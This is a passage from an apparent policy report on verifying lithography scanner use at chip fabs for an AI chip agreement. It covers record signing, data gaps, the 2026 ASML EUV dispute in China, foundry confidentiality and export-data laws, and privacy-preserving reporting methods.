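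SEMI, the industry association behind GEM, also publishes cybersecurity standards. E187 sets basic requirements for the computers in fab equipment, such as a supported operating system, network security, malware protection and security event logs. E188 is meant to keep malware out by having suppliers scan equipment and report known vulnerabilities when they deliver or service it. E191 defines how the computers in equipment report their security status to the fab, including their software version.

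All three standards are meant to protect a fab from hackers and infected equipment. They don't require anyone to chain production records, sign them with a key that the fab can't use freely, or deposit hashes outside the fab. The security logs under E187 might help a verifier find out who had access to a computer, but they don't record wafers. E191 comes closest to attestation, but its status reports come from the computer's own software, which could be altered to report anything. The standards mainly cover equipment that suppliers are about to deliver, so they do little for the Sun workstation.

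In *Building a Safer, More Connected Semiconductor Ecosystem*, Weber calls the current connectivity standards inadequate for work shared between fabs and suppliers. Weber works for PDF Solutions, which sells secureWISE as the remedy. Weber's proposal covers secure access and file transfer, and does not mention proving production to an outsider. SEMI would still be a sensible place to standardise signed production messages, since scanner makers and fabs already follow its formats.

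### What exists and what is missing

No public source describes a scanner that signs its production records for an outside verifier. Most of the parts are available separately.

| Part | Available today | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | Yes, in public certificate logs | Software for scanner records, and agreed record formats |
| Time-stamps and deposits | Yes, commercially since 1995 | Depositaries that rival states would accept |
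| Signing chips and counters | Yes, in ordinary computers | A sealed signer that both sides can inspect |
| Line box | Ordinary network equipment can copy messages | A version for SECS/GEM, tested in a working fab |
| Verifier's wafer counter | Suitable sensors exist | A sealed version that fabs will allow near a scanner |
| Signing inside the scanner | Not publicly known | New software from each scanner maker |

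Nobody has published a development time for any of these measures. Ansari cites an estimate that a more ambitious device, a tamper-resistant meter inside AI chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A line box should take less time because it needs no new processor, although fabs would want long trials before allowing it near their scanners. Hashing the files that already pass through secureWISE could probably begin much sooner. It would be worth doing first, because a better signer installed later can't protect records that the fab has already had years to edit.

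## Disconnected fabs and gaps in the data

Signed records are useful only if they reach the verifier, and a scanner can stop sending data for many reasons. Equipment makers need a fab's permission to connect to its machines, and the fab may refuse. Sanctions may force the maker to end its service. Networks fail, and a scanner under repair may be switched off for days. Someone who wants to hide production can also disconnect the scanner deliberately.

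Gaps in the data look the same from outside at first, whatever their cause. If only the network failed, the scanner kept recording and the log is still on its disk, so the fab can deliver it late with every pass included. If the scanner was off, there may be nothing to deliver, and the verifier needs other evidence that the scanner was idle.

The pattern of gaps also helps identify their cause. The example fab's ten scanners probably share one server for outside connections, so a network failure should interrupt data from all of them at once. A repair interrupts data from only one scanner and usually leaves a parts order and a service report. If one scanner stops sending data while its track keeps coating wafers, the verifier should send an inspector.

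### How long a scanner can run without its maker

A scanner can expose wafers without sending any message to ASML, because the track and the host are both inside the fab. A disconnected scanner can therefore keep working until it needs a repair, part or software update that the fab can't provide.

ChinaTalk's *Lithography* reports that ASML's immersion DUV scanners often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. Chinese fabs have also upgraded older immersion scanners without ASML's help, using reverse-engineered and grey-market components, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times.

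ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made a similar point in November 2026 while arguing against a ban on servicing scanners in China. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports him saying that some fabs had lost service from other equipment makers and were still running normally. He predicted that if ASML left, someone else would start servicing its scanners almost immediately. Fouquet has a commercial reason to say this, because a ban would cost ASML business, but his account fits the other evidence.

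EUV scanners depend much more on their maker. Evertiq, an electronics news site, writes that the scanners need many technicians and would stop working without them. The sources behind the remote shut-off story said that EUV scanners soon fail without ASML's spare parts. No public source gives the time to failure in days.

ASML's engineers could still maintain an air-gapped scanner, one with no connection to any outside network, by visiting it in person. A cautious verifier would assume that a disconnected DUV scanner can run for months and an EUV scanner at least until the next part fails.

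### Connections at Chinese fabs in 2026

Nobody has published how many scanners in China send data to ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number of ASML DUV machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, estimates about 350 immersion scanners. Most of the world's 300-millimetre fabs use secureWISE, and many of them are in China, so some Chinese scanners are probably connected.

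Fouquet's comments also suggest that ASML still had information about the condition of its machines in China in November. He said that a maker knows a machine's condition by servicing it, and that ASML would lose "control" of the machine if the company left. But engineers can learn a machine's condition on site, so his comments don't show that the scanners send data over a network.

According to @lithos_graphein, the scanners generate machine data that even the fabs running them can't see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. If that is right, the data could be valuable to a verifier, because a fab would find it hard to falsify entries it can't read. But the fab also couldn't check the data for trade secrets before handing it over.

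This source could soon disappear. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. IO+ reports that the bill would end ASML's maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China. By late November the MATCH Act was attached to the Senate's defence bill but was not yet law.

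Earlier attempts to restrict servicing had limited success. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a report that the Dutch government would let some maintenance licences expire at the end of 2024. In June 2026, however, the Netherlands was still resisting a ban on its engineers servicing certain restricted machines in China. China has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished whether it leaves China or stays.

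ChinaTalk argues that no Chinese company can run immersion scanners in secret, because ASML accounts for every one of them. That is reasonable while ASML's engineers visit the machines. If Congress ends those visits, ASML's record of where the scanners are will gradually go out of date, and governments that want to verify chip production in China will need another source.

### Scanners that never reported to ASML

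ASML's data never covered its competitors' machines. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners capable of mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. (ArF, or argon fluoride, is the gas mixture in lasers that produce 193-nanometre light.) @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. Canon's machines print less demanding layers, so a verifier could ignore them when counting only the finest layers, but not when counting all of a fab's exposures.

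Chinese scanners are a growing exception. Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment's most advanced model can officially make 90 nm chips, Asia Times reports, and in September 2024 China's industry ministry recommended one domestic machine for 130 nm chips and another for 65 nm. These machines fall far short of what AI chips require, but SMIC has begun testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC hopes to use it in production from 2027. The Financial Times compared the scanner to an ASML model from 2008. Yuliangsheng has reportedly delivered three lithography machines to fabs.

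For these machines, a verifier would need data from the maker or the fab. If the scanner follows the SEMI standards, a device on the line between it and the fab's host computer could record its messages, as with an ASML machine. A Chinese maker's archive would be weaker evidence about a Chinese fab than ASML's archive, because the Chinese maker and the fab answer to the same government.

### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner in China

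ASML's monitoring became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026. *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* (Hawkins and Leonard, Bloomberg, 19 June) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that one of its EUV scanners might have reached China. Export controls have always barred these scanners from the country.

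After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". The document listed 314 EUV machines in operation around the world and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. It also said that ASML could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity", and that customers couldn't move a machine without ASML because it needs special handling.

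Unnamed senior US officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. They refused to show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources, and wouldn't say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. They also wouldn't explain why the government hadn't taken tougher action if they had such evidence.

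ASML denied both accusations, telling Shah, Dey and Peverieri (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*) that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said customs would lead any investigation but that the government hadn't started anything in response to the American claims.

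Some industry observers ridiculed the idea. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs extensive installation and calibration (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, South China Morning Post). Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that American concerns might reflect Chinese progress with older machines rather than a failure by ASML to follow the rules.

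ASML's document is fairly good evidence that none of the 314 working machines had gone to China. Moving one would break its connection, and ASML's engineers would find it missing on their next visit. The visits are probably the better safeguard, because someone could maintain the connection with a computer that imitates the scanner but couldn't fool an engineer who had come to replace a part.

A lost connection is weak evidence on its own that a machine has been moved. If each of the 314 machines lost its link for one day a year for innocent reasons, almost one would be offline on an average day. The value of ASML's alarm therefore depends on the follow-up, and the published accounts don't describe how quickly anyone checks. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its subheading that ASML tracks every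 EUV system in real time, but detecting a lost connection doesn't reveal where a machine is.

The 26 decommissioned machines are a bigger gap. A machine that no longer runs has no working connection to lose, and it may no longer get service visits. Bloomberg's account of the document doesn't give the machines' locations or condition, and they could have been scrapped, stored or taken apart for spares. The count also doesn't cover loose components, which were what the US officials claimed to have evidence of, or EUV machines that ASML didn't build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in China.

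An independent count could settle most of this. ASML could give a neutral inspector the serial number and location of every EUV machine it had ever shipped, and the inspector could check each one in person. There would be 340 to find (314 working and 26 retired), plus any still in transit or being installed. Sampling wouldn't help much, because if one machine were missing, checking a random half would give only a 50 per cent chance of discovering it. But the machines are large and most are in a few companies' fabs, so 340 is few enough to check individually.

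The American evidence is harder to weigh because outsiders haven't seen it. Governments have good reasons to protect sources, and intelligence services led nuclear inspectors to several secret sites. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, notes that the United States had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Congress was considering the MATCH Act, and ASML expected to earn about a fifth of its 2026 revenue in China.

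A verifier should treat evidence like this as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. The officials could have confidentially given Dutch customs a date, a port and a description of the transport equipment without revealing how they knew. Customs could then have compared these with export declarations and ASML's inventory. If the United States wouldn't share even that much with an investigator it trusted, a verifier should give the accusation very little weight against a company that had put its own numbers in writing.

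### Getting records out without a live link

A fab that refuses a live connection can still supply records. The simplest method is to store them in the fab until an inspector collects them. Assuming 200 bytes per event and 100 bytes per exposed field, each scanner in the example fab would produce about 3 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Local storage gives the fab 90 days to edit the files. Depositing a hash every evening would cut this to one day. This needs no data connection, because a hash is only 64 characters long and staff could read it over the telephone.

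A one-way link, or data diode, lets information leave the fab but not enter it. One common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the fab's end and only a receiver at the other. Nobody can send a shut-off command through it, but the receiver also can't acknowledge messages or request lost ones, so the sender has to number its messages and transmit each one several times to keep an occasional error from creating a gap.

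The verifier also can't help date the records by sending a disconnected fab a new random number each morning. Staff could instead enter a public number that nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a lottery.

A sealed recorder is the signing box on the line to the host, with a large memory and no outside connection. Inspectors check its seals and copy its contents. The fab can't edit them without breaking in, although it can cut the power or feed the box false messages. A battery and an internal clock would let the recorder show when the power went off and for how long.

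| Method | Delay before the verifier can read a record | Time the fab has to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | Seconds to minutes | Almost none after sending |
| Local storage, collected quarterly | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |
| Local storage with daily hashes | Up to 90 days | Up to one day |
| Sealed recorder, read quarterly | Up to 90 days | None, if the seals hold |

The acceptable delay depends partly on how long wafers stay in the fab, which is about four months in the example fab. If inspectors visit every 90 days, every wafer will be in the building during at least one visit, and the inspectors can compare the records with the wafers. If visits are six months apart, a wafer could start and finish between them. Fabs can hurry priority lots, so an agreement should base the interval between visits on the fastest lot, not the average.

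Quarterly collection might be good enough for a yearly cap. It would be too slow for an agreement that bans some chips outright, since a fab could break the rules for three months before anyone read the evidence.

### What a gap could hide

Data that arrive late can still be checked, but lost data leave a permanent gap in the count. Suppose one of the example fab's scanners sends no data for 72 hours and its log for that period is lost. At its usual rate, it could have made 9,000 passes in that time. With 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that is enough for 450 wafers, or about 27,000 die sites. If a network failure disconnected all ten scanners for the same period and their logs were also lost, the gap would be about 270,000 die sites.

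The machine could have run faster than its usual rate while it wasn't sending records. If it was an NXE:3600D running at its rated 160 wafers an hour, it could have made 11,520 passes in those 72 hours, enough for 576 wafers at 20 passes each.

Hiding finished wafers is harder than these lost-capacity figures suggest, because no wafer can go through all its layers in three days. The scanner might have printed one layer on as many as 9,000 wafers, but each would need another 19 EUV exposures, and any outside the gap would appear in other records.

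Many short gaps would suit a cheat better. Exposing a lot of 25 wafers takes 12 minutes at the example fab's rate, so twenty 12-minute gaps, spread over four months and timed to match the lot's visits, would hide all of its EUV exposures. Those gaps total only four hours for 25 wafers and about 1,500 die sites. Seventy-two hours of such gaps would cover 18 lots, or the same 450 wafers, but with every layer printed.

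A rule that ignored outages shorter than an hour would therefore be easy to exploit. The agreement should limit the total length of all gaps over a year as well as the length of any one gap. Even a 1 per cent allowance would leave room for 5,475 wafers a year in the example fab, or about 328,500 die sites.

### Rules for silent scanners

The simplest rule is to assume that a scanner was producing at full speed whenever its records are missing. For the 72-hour gap, the verifier adds 450 wafers to the fab's count, or 576 if the agreement uses the machine's rated speed, without having to establish the cause. This gives the fab a reason to keep reporting. It works best when the fab is close to a yearly cap, because a fab far below its cap would lose nothing by not reporting. The rule also can't show which chips the scanner printed.

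Counting passes for days without data can also overstate an honest fab's output. At the 84 per cent availability of High-NA machines in July 2026, a scanner that sent no data while it was down would be silent for about 58 days a year. Counting 3,000 passes for each of those days would add 8,760 wafers that it never made.

A fairer rule lets the fab prove that the scanner was idle. The best evidence comes from counters that only go up, which an inspector has to read only twice, before and after the gap. The laser in a busy immersion scanner fires about 130 million pulses a day, so its counter would rise by nearly 390 million during a 72-hour gap. Calibration alone might add a few million. For an EUV machine, the track's wafer count and a separate electricity meter could provide similar evidence.

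Layer counts can also help. If later wafers have layers that don't appear in the records, the scanner with missing data probably printed them. The verifier can add those passes to the count and assume full production only for the time that remains unexplained.

The most severe rule would stop production at any fab that cannot be tracked, and Koopmanschap and Barten include it in the regime they consider technically sufficient. Their survey deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be the most difficult part of a halt. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, stopping the example fab would cost about $15 million a day, which is far too much to lose over one failed cable.

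A fab that sent no data before the order to halt would send none after it, so monitors would also need another way to check that it had stopped. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime requires operators to switch off AI chips that monitors can't verify, and requires monitors to confirm continuously that the chips stay off. The equivalent in a fab might be seals on the reticle stores, meters on the scanners and inspectors on site.

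A halting rule could also be abused if tracking depended on the scanner's maker. Washington could force ASML out of China, cut off its data and then demand that the fabs close because they could no longer be tracked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, so the council judging the case would include both the country with the fabs and the country that cut off their data. An agreement should therefore count a fab as untrackable only if its operator also refuses the alternatives, such as a sealed recorder and regular visits.

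A workable rule would probably use all three responses in order. The fab would first get a few days to deliver late records or prove that the scanner was idle. The verifier would then count any unexplained time as full production and send an inspector if the yearly allowance ran out. A halt would apply only to fabs that kept inspectors out or repeatedly lost records they had agreed to keep.

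## What foundries would refuse to share

An honest fab can have good reasons to withhold records. A foundry makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and its scanner records contain some of their secrets as well as its own. An agreement that treated every refusal as suspicious would soon lead to disputes with honest fabs.

### What each record would reveal

Chipmakers rarely discuss which scanner records they guard most closely, so the order in this table, from least to most sensitive, is a judgement based on what outsiders could do with each record.

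| Data | A rival could learn | A customer could learn | A hostile state could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly passes | How badly the fab needs orders | Whether to press for a lower price | How much production an attack would stop |
| Downtime | How reliable the machines are | Whether deliveries may be late | Which spare parts the fab most depends on |
| Reticle names | How many products the fab makes, and when new ones start | When a competitor's chip enters production, if the names can be matched to products | Little, without a key to the names |
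| Passes per layer | How many layers the process has, and which ones the fab splits | Where production is held up | Which machines limit output |
| Overlay corrections | How well the fab has matched its scanners | Little | How to align split DUV exposures |
| Yield | The cost of each working chip | How far the fab could cut its price | How many chips a given number of wafers provides |
| Customer and product names | Which customers to court | A competitor's order volumes | Which companies to sanction or hack |
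| Dose and illumination | Settings that took years to develop | Little | A shortcut for its own fabs |

Foundries would be least willing to share recipe settings, because these stay useful for so long. The size of an order matters much less once the chip is on sale, but the illumination settings for a difficult layer could help a rival for as long as anyone makes that generation of chip. Knowing the dose and illumination would spare a rival many failed experiments, though it wouldn't be enough to copy the process, which also depends on the resist, the etching and the corrections on the reticle.

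Overlay corrections are harder to classify as safe or sensitive. They depend on the quirks of particular machines, so a rival couldn't simply load them into its own scanners. But a verifier might use the same quirks to detect forged records, and a leak would give forgers realistic values to imitate.

A foundry can choose to disclose its own downtime, but customer names are also the customers' secret.

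The order would differ for other kinds of chipmaker. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quotes a source who thought memory makers had more to lose than foundries from a leak of stock levels and prices. Memory chips go into many different devices, so customers can compare suppliers easily.

### How two totals can reveal an order

Suppose the example fab reports, without naming customers, 900,000 EUV passes for one month, of which 540,000 were for phone chips. The remaining 360,000 passes amount to 18,000 wafers at 20 passes each. If everyone in the industry knows that the fab's only other customer designs AI chips, that customer's competitors can work out the size of its order.

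A third figure, the number of working dies, would reveal the yield. The draft treaty would track every AI chip, so a verifier might also learn that those 18,000 wafers produced 432,000 working dies. At 60 die sites per wafer, the wafers had room for 1.08 million, which puts the yield at 40 per cent. If the yield was 60 per cent the month before, the fab has a serious problem, and the customer's competitors could plan for a shortage of its chips.

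Grouping customers together hides their individual orders only if each group is large enough. In a group of two, each customer can subtract its own order from the total to get the other's.

### The 2021 questionnaire

The US government tried to collect some of this information during the chip shortage of 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) put 13 questions to chipmakers and their suppliers and another 13 to companies that buy chips. The bureau asked chipmakers for their process nodes and their sales since 2019, broken down by expected use. For products with the largest order backlogs, it also asked for the past month's sales, where the products were made, and the top three customers with each one's share of sales. Other questions covered lead times, stocks, spare capacity and expansion plans, but none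 asked for yields, recipes or machine data.

Companies could mark answers as confidential if they gave a legal reason and supplied a public version. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies didn't comply, "they'll leave me no choice", according to Caixin Global's *TSMC weighs response to US call for supply chain disclosures* (2021). She was considering using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era national security law.

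Some of TSMC's Taiwanese investors asked a court to stop the company from giving data to Washington. TSMC did submit three documents, which it said contained no customer-specific information, according to Caixin Global's *Chipmaker TSMC assures customer confidentiality in data submission to Washington* (2021). Samsung also withheld customer information, saying "Contract terms do not allow us to disclose it," according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung also withheld the size of its inventory and marked everything it submitted as confidential.

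Other companies made different choices about what to disclose. The memory maker SK Hynix made some of its answers public and kept others confidential. Israel's Tower Semiconductor described its customers' industries without naming the customers. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, left most of the form blank but attached a data sheet that the public couldn't open, so it may have told the government much more than appears on the form.

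Lee and Yang's source feared that a leak of all the requested information would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". Kim Young-woo, an analyst at SK Securities, thought it was politically dangerous to tell the United States about Chinese customers.

According to The Korea Times (2021), South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, objected openly, telling the US trade representative that the request was too broad and covered trade secrets. Taiwan's government was calmer. Its economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, stressed that the request was voluntary and said American officials had promised not to leak the data, according to Taiwan News. Another Taiwanese minister, who sat on TSMC's board, assured legislators that the company wouldn't hand over confidential customer information. In China, state media and social networks speculated that TSMC's answers might threaten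 the country. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance* saw little threat and called the submission standard practice.

The Commerce Department compromised by letting companies group their sales into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing customers, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021).

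The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) counted more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker, and rated their quality as high. The responses were enough to study the chip shortage. They showed that buyers' median stock of the hardest chips to find had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and they allowed the department to identify the process nodes with the worst shortages. The department was still pressing companies whose answers were less complete.

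But Raimondo also wanted to know whether anyone was hoarding chips, according to Bloomberg's *All major chipmakers pledge to give U.S. requested data*. The published results identify no hoarders, and industry totals would have made it hard to find any. Aggregated data would similarly make it hard for a verifier to find a fab that breaks an agreement.

### The US foundry rule

In January 2025 the US foundry due diligence rule started requiring foundries to hand over some of the customer information they had withheld in 2021. The rule presumes that processors made at 16 nm or below need an export licence unless the government trusts the designer or, in some cases, the transistor count is low enough.

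The Bureau of Industry and Security began with a list of 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and AMD. A designer not on the list could be "authorised" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain other places, had no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and agreed to let the foundry report on it. The foundry reports quarterly on these designers, their chips and the quantities sold. The reports also include a vetting form with questions about warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination.

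The reports go well beyond what Samsung and TSMC were willing to share in 2021, probably because a designer that won't cooperate now loses an easy way to buy advanced chips. But the rule doesn't require scanner records, and foundries don't have to file reports on approved designers, which include many of the biggest customers.

A foundry's reports on any one designer are temporary. An authorised designer must eventually apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for approval, and its authorised status expires 180 days after it applies. If the bureau approves it, the foundry can stop reporting. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from April 2026 to 31 December 2026.

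For a while it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025 the bureau stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of limits on chip exports. The House Select Committee on China pointed out that the worldwide licence requirement behind the foundry rule had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, so foundries might conclude that both had lapsed. In its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier considered the foundry rule still in effect.

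The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of the doubt in November. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the presumption about advanced chips, but left fewer ways to avoid it. The new version is already in force, though Morrison Foerster notes that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The change affects designers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For these designers, a transistor count from the foundry or packaging company is no longer enough, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. 이 writes that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies in Southeast Asia. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are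 South Korean and could lose business. The change also shifts more of the vetting from foundries to the US government, because a Singaporean designer now has to give US officials details of its ownership to win approval. Without that approval, its foundry needs a licence.

Other licences can also require commercial data. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip exports to state how many of the chips they have shipped within the United States.

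The foundry rule is therefore good evidence that foundries will give customer names and quantities to a government that can block their sales, but weaker evidence that they would give them to an international body whose staff might include officials from a rival state. When South Korean chipmakers faced reviews for American subsidies in 2023, their industry association asked even the US government for nondisclosure terms on sensitive data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US*.

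### Laws against sending data abroad

A foundry willing to share its records might still need its government's permission. South Korea's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2023) is meant to stop companies from giving foreigners technology vital to national security or competitiveness without the government's knowledge. Before exporting a technology on an official list, a company needs approval if the state helped pay for its development, and otherwise has to notify the government. Recipes for advanced chips could easily count as such technology, but a monthly pass total probably wouldn't, because nobody could make a chip with it.

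Taiwan's National Security Act, amended in 2022, sets long prison terms for leaking trade secrets in key technologies to foreign powers. Taiwan's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. The law targets theft and unauthorised disclosure, so it might put an employee who passed records to an inspector without permission at greater risk than a foundry that agreed to share its own.

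China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty inspector may not count as a court or a law-enforcement agency. Other provisions require a security review before "important data" leaves the country, and the authorities have wide discretion over which data count as important. A Chinese fab would be unwise to send even a pass total abroad without asking the authorities first.

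Governments that sign an agreement can write exemptions into these laws, so none of them rules out verification. Without clear exemptions, though, a government that regretted signing could use the laws to delay every request. Separately, Taiwan might not be able to join the treaty because most states don't recognise it. There is a precedent for working around this: the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States.

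### The "eyes and ears" allegation

If the fab won't share its records, a verifier could ask ASML for its copies. Customers would then worry about who else ASML might share them with. A book published in the Netherlands in November 2025, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The Most Important Machine in the World"), has given them more reason to worry. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book alleges that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears in China" and to provide information about its Chinese customers. ASML supposedly made the offer after breaking an informal agreement to limit its sales of DUV scanners in China.

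ASML rejected the story in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), calling any reference to such an offer factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". The company also denied that it would knowingly break an agreement with any government, and said it had warned the authors in writing before publication that the book contained serious inaccuracies.

The allegation remains unproven because the press accounts include no document that would settle it. They also don't show what kind of information ASML supposedly offered. Service engineers could report on a fab's expansion or its newest machines without using a scanner's log.

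A Chinese fab cannot check ASML's denial, however, and the denial covers only part of the fab's concern. ASML says it obeys all applicable laws, so a customer has to consider what would happen if the Dutch government ordered ASML to hand over data. Digitimes' *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* presents the affair as a test of whether a chip equipment supplier can stay neutral. The United States has doubts about ASML too, judging by its accusation in June 2026 that an EUV scanner might have reached China.

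A fab that fears spying can restrict what ASML downloads or disconnect its scanners. To prevent this, an agreement could require ASML to give the fab a copy of everything it sends the verifier, and forbid ASML from sending the same data to any single government. The fab would still have to trust ASML to obey, but it would at least know what the verifier had received.

### The foundries' case and the verifiers' case

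A foundry's business depends on rival customers trusting it with their designs. NVIDIA and AMD compete to sell AI chips, and TSMC makes chips for both. If either believed its order volumes were reaching the other through an inspection agency, it would have good reason to move some of its work elsewhere. A treaty wouldn't automatically release TSMC from its contracts, so the foundry could be sued for cooperating and penalized for refusing.

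The risk of theft strengthens the foundries' case for refusing to share recipes and orders. An agency that held them for every leading fab would be a prime target for spies, and nobody can make a leaked recipe secret again. An employee could also carry a quarter's detailed records from the example fab out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. A leak would harm the foundries even if they had complied with every rule.

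Verifiers can reply that totals are easy to supply because they are so hard to check. Suppose the example fab made AI chips on 5 per cent of its wafers and declared them as phone chips. Its monthly pass totals would still be accurate, even though it had misdeclared 27,375 wafers a year, with about 1.6 million die sites. Categories such as "mobile" wouldn't help, since the fab decides which wafers belong in them. Inspectors also can't use totals to pick wafers at random and compare them with the log, because that requires a list of individual wafers.

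Verifiers' needs conflict with recipe secrecy less than foundries fear. A verifier needs dose and illumination settings mainly to confirm the process node or test a suspicious claim, and could examine the settings for a few layers inside the fab without taking a copy. Pass totals are much more useful to a verifier than these settings and much less risky for a foundry to disclose, so foundries have a fairly weak case for withholding them from a verifier that can keep them confidential.

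Information about customers and products is the hardest to agree on. In 2021, chipmakers objected most firmly to disclosing customer names, but a verifier that can't tell one customer's product from another's will struggle to enforce a limit on AI chips. A foundry could reasonably insist on replacing the names with codes, as long as the verifier could identify the customer behind a code when the evidence justified it.

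### What fabs might agree to share

The 2021 request and the foundry rule provide direct evidence for only some of these entries, and the rest are judgements. "Under protection" means the verifier receives the data but can't publish them or pass them on.

| Data | Likely response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Process nodes in use | Given freely | Judgement; many foundries advertise them |
| Sales by broad use | Given under protection | Evidence: the 2021 compromise |
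| Size of stocks | Refused if the request is voluntary | Evidence: Samsung in 2021 |
| Monthly passes | Given under protection | Judgement |
| Downtime | Given under protection | Judgement |
| Passes per layer | Given under protection | Judgement |
| Reticle names | Given under protection, as codes | Judgement |
| Customer names | Refused if voluntary; given under protection if refusal costs sales | Evidence: the 2021 request and the foundry rule |
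| Product names and quantities | Given under protection if refusal costs sales | Evidence: the foundry rule, for some designers |
| Yield | Refused | Judgement |
| Overlay corrections | Refused, except for inspection inside the fab | Judgement |
| Dose and illumination | Refused, except for inspection inside the fab | Judgement |

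## Reporting scanner use without revealing recipes or customers

A verifier can check whether a fab stayed under a limit without seeing its recipes, and possibly without reading individual records. The table lists six ways for a fab to report on its scanners while withholding some of the data, from the simplest to the most demanding. All six depend on the fab's records being true.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What else it has to trust | Maturity |
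|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed totals | Passes per month, some months late | The fab's arithmetic | Routine in business statistics |
| Totals by class of chip | The same, split into "AI", "phone" and so on | The fab's sorting of its wafers | Chipmakers accepted it for sales in 2021 |
| Agreed auditor | The auditor's verdict | The auditor | Routine in finance |
| Jointly inspected computer | Pass or fail | The computer | Prototypes for nuclear warheads |
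| Secure computation | One result from several parties' data | That the parties running it don't all collude | Works elsewhere, untried on fab data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated claim about the records is true | The mathematics and the software | Common in cryptocurrencies, untried on fab data |

### Totals and auditors

Delaying reports makes the totals safer to share, because an order's size soon stops being useful to competitors, but it also gives a cheat more time to produce chips undetected. If reports came six months late, the example fab could make about 274,000 wafers before anyone saw the first sign of a violation.

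Totals by class tell the verifier more, but a small class can still expose an order, and the fab does the sorting itself.

An agreed auditor could check the sorting. The auditor would read the full records inside the fab, compare some of them with wafers and reticles, and tell the verifier only whether the declaration was right. This has some precedent. Baker notes that states let nuclear inspectors work physically close to sensitive information. It would be harder to find an auditor that rival governments and rival chipmakers would all trust with every customer's orders.

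### A machine that answers only pass or fail

A computer could read the records instead. Both sides would inspect it, the fab would load its data, and a green or red light would show the result. Arms control researchers call such a device an information barrier. They want one because inspectors need to confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning how to build one.

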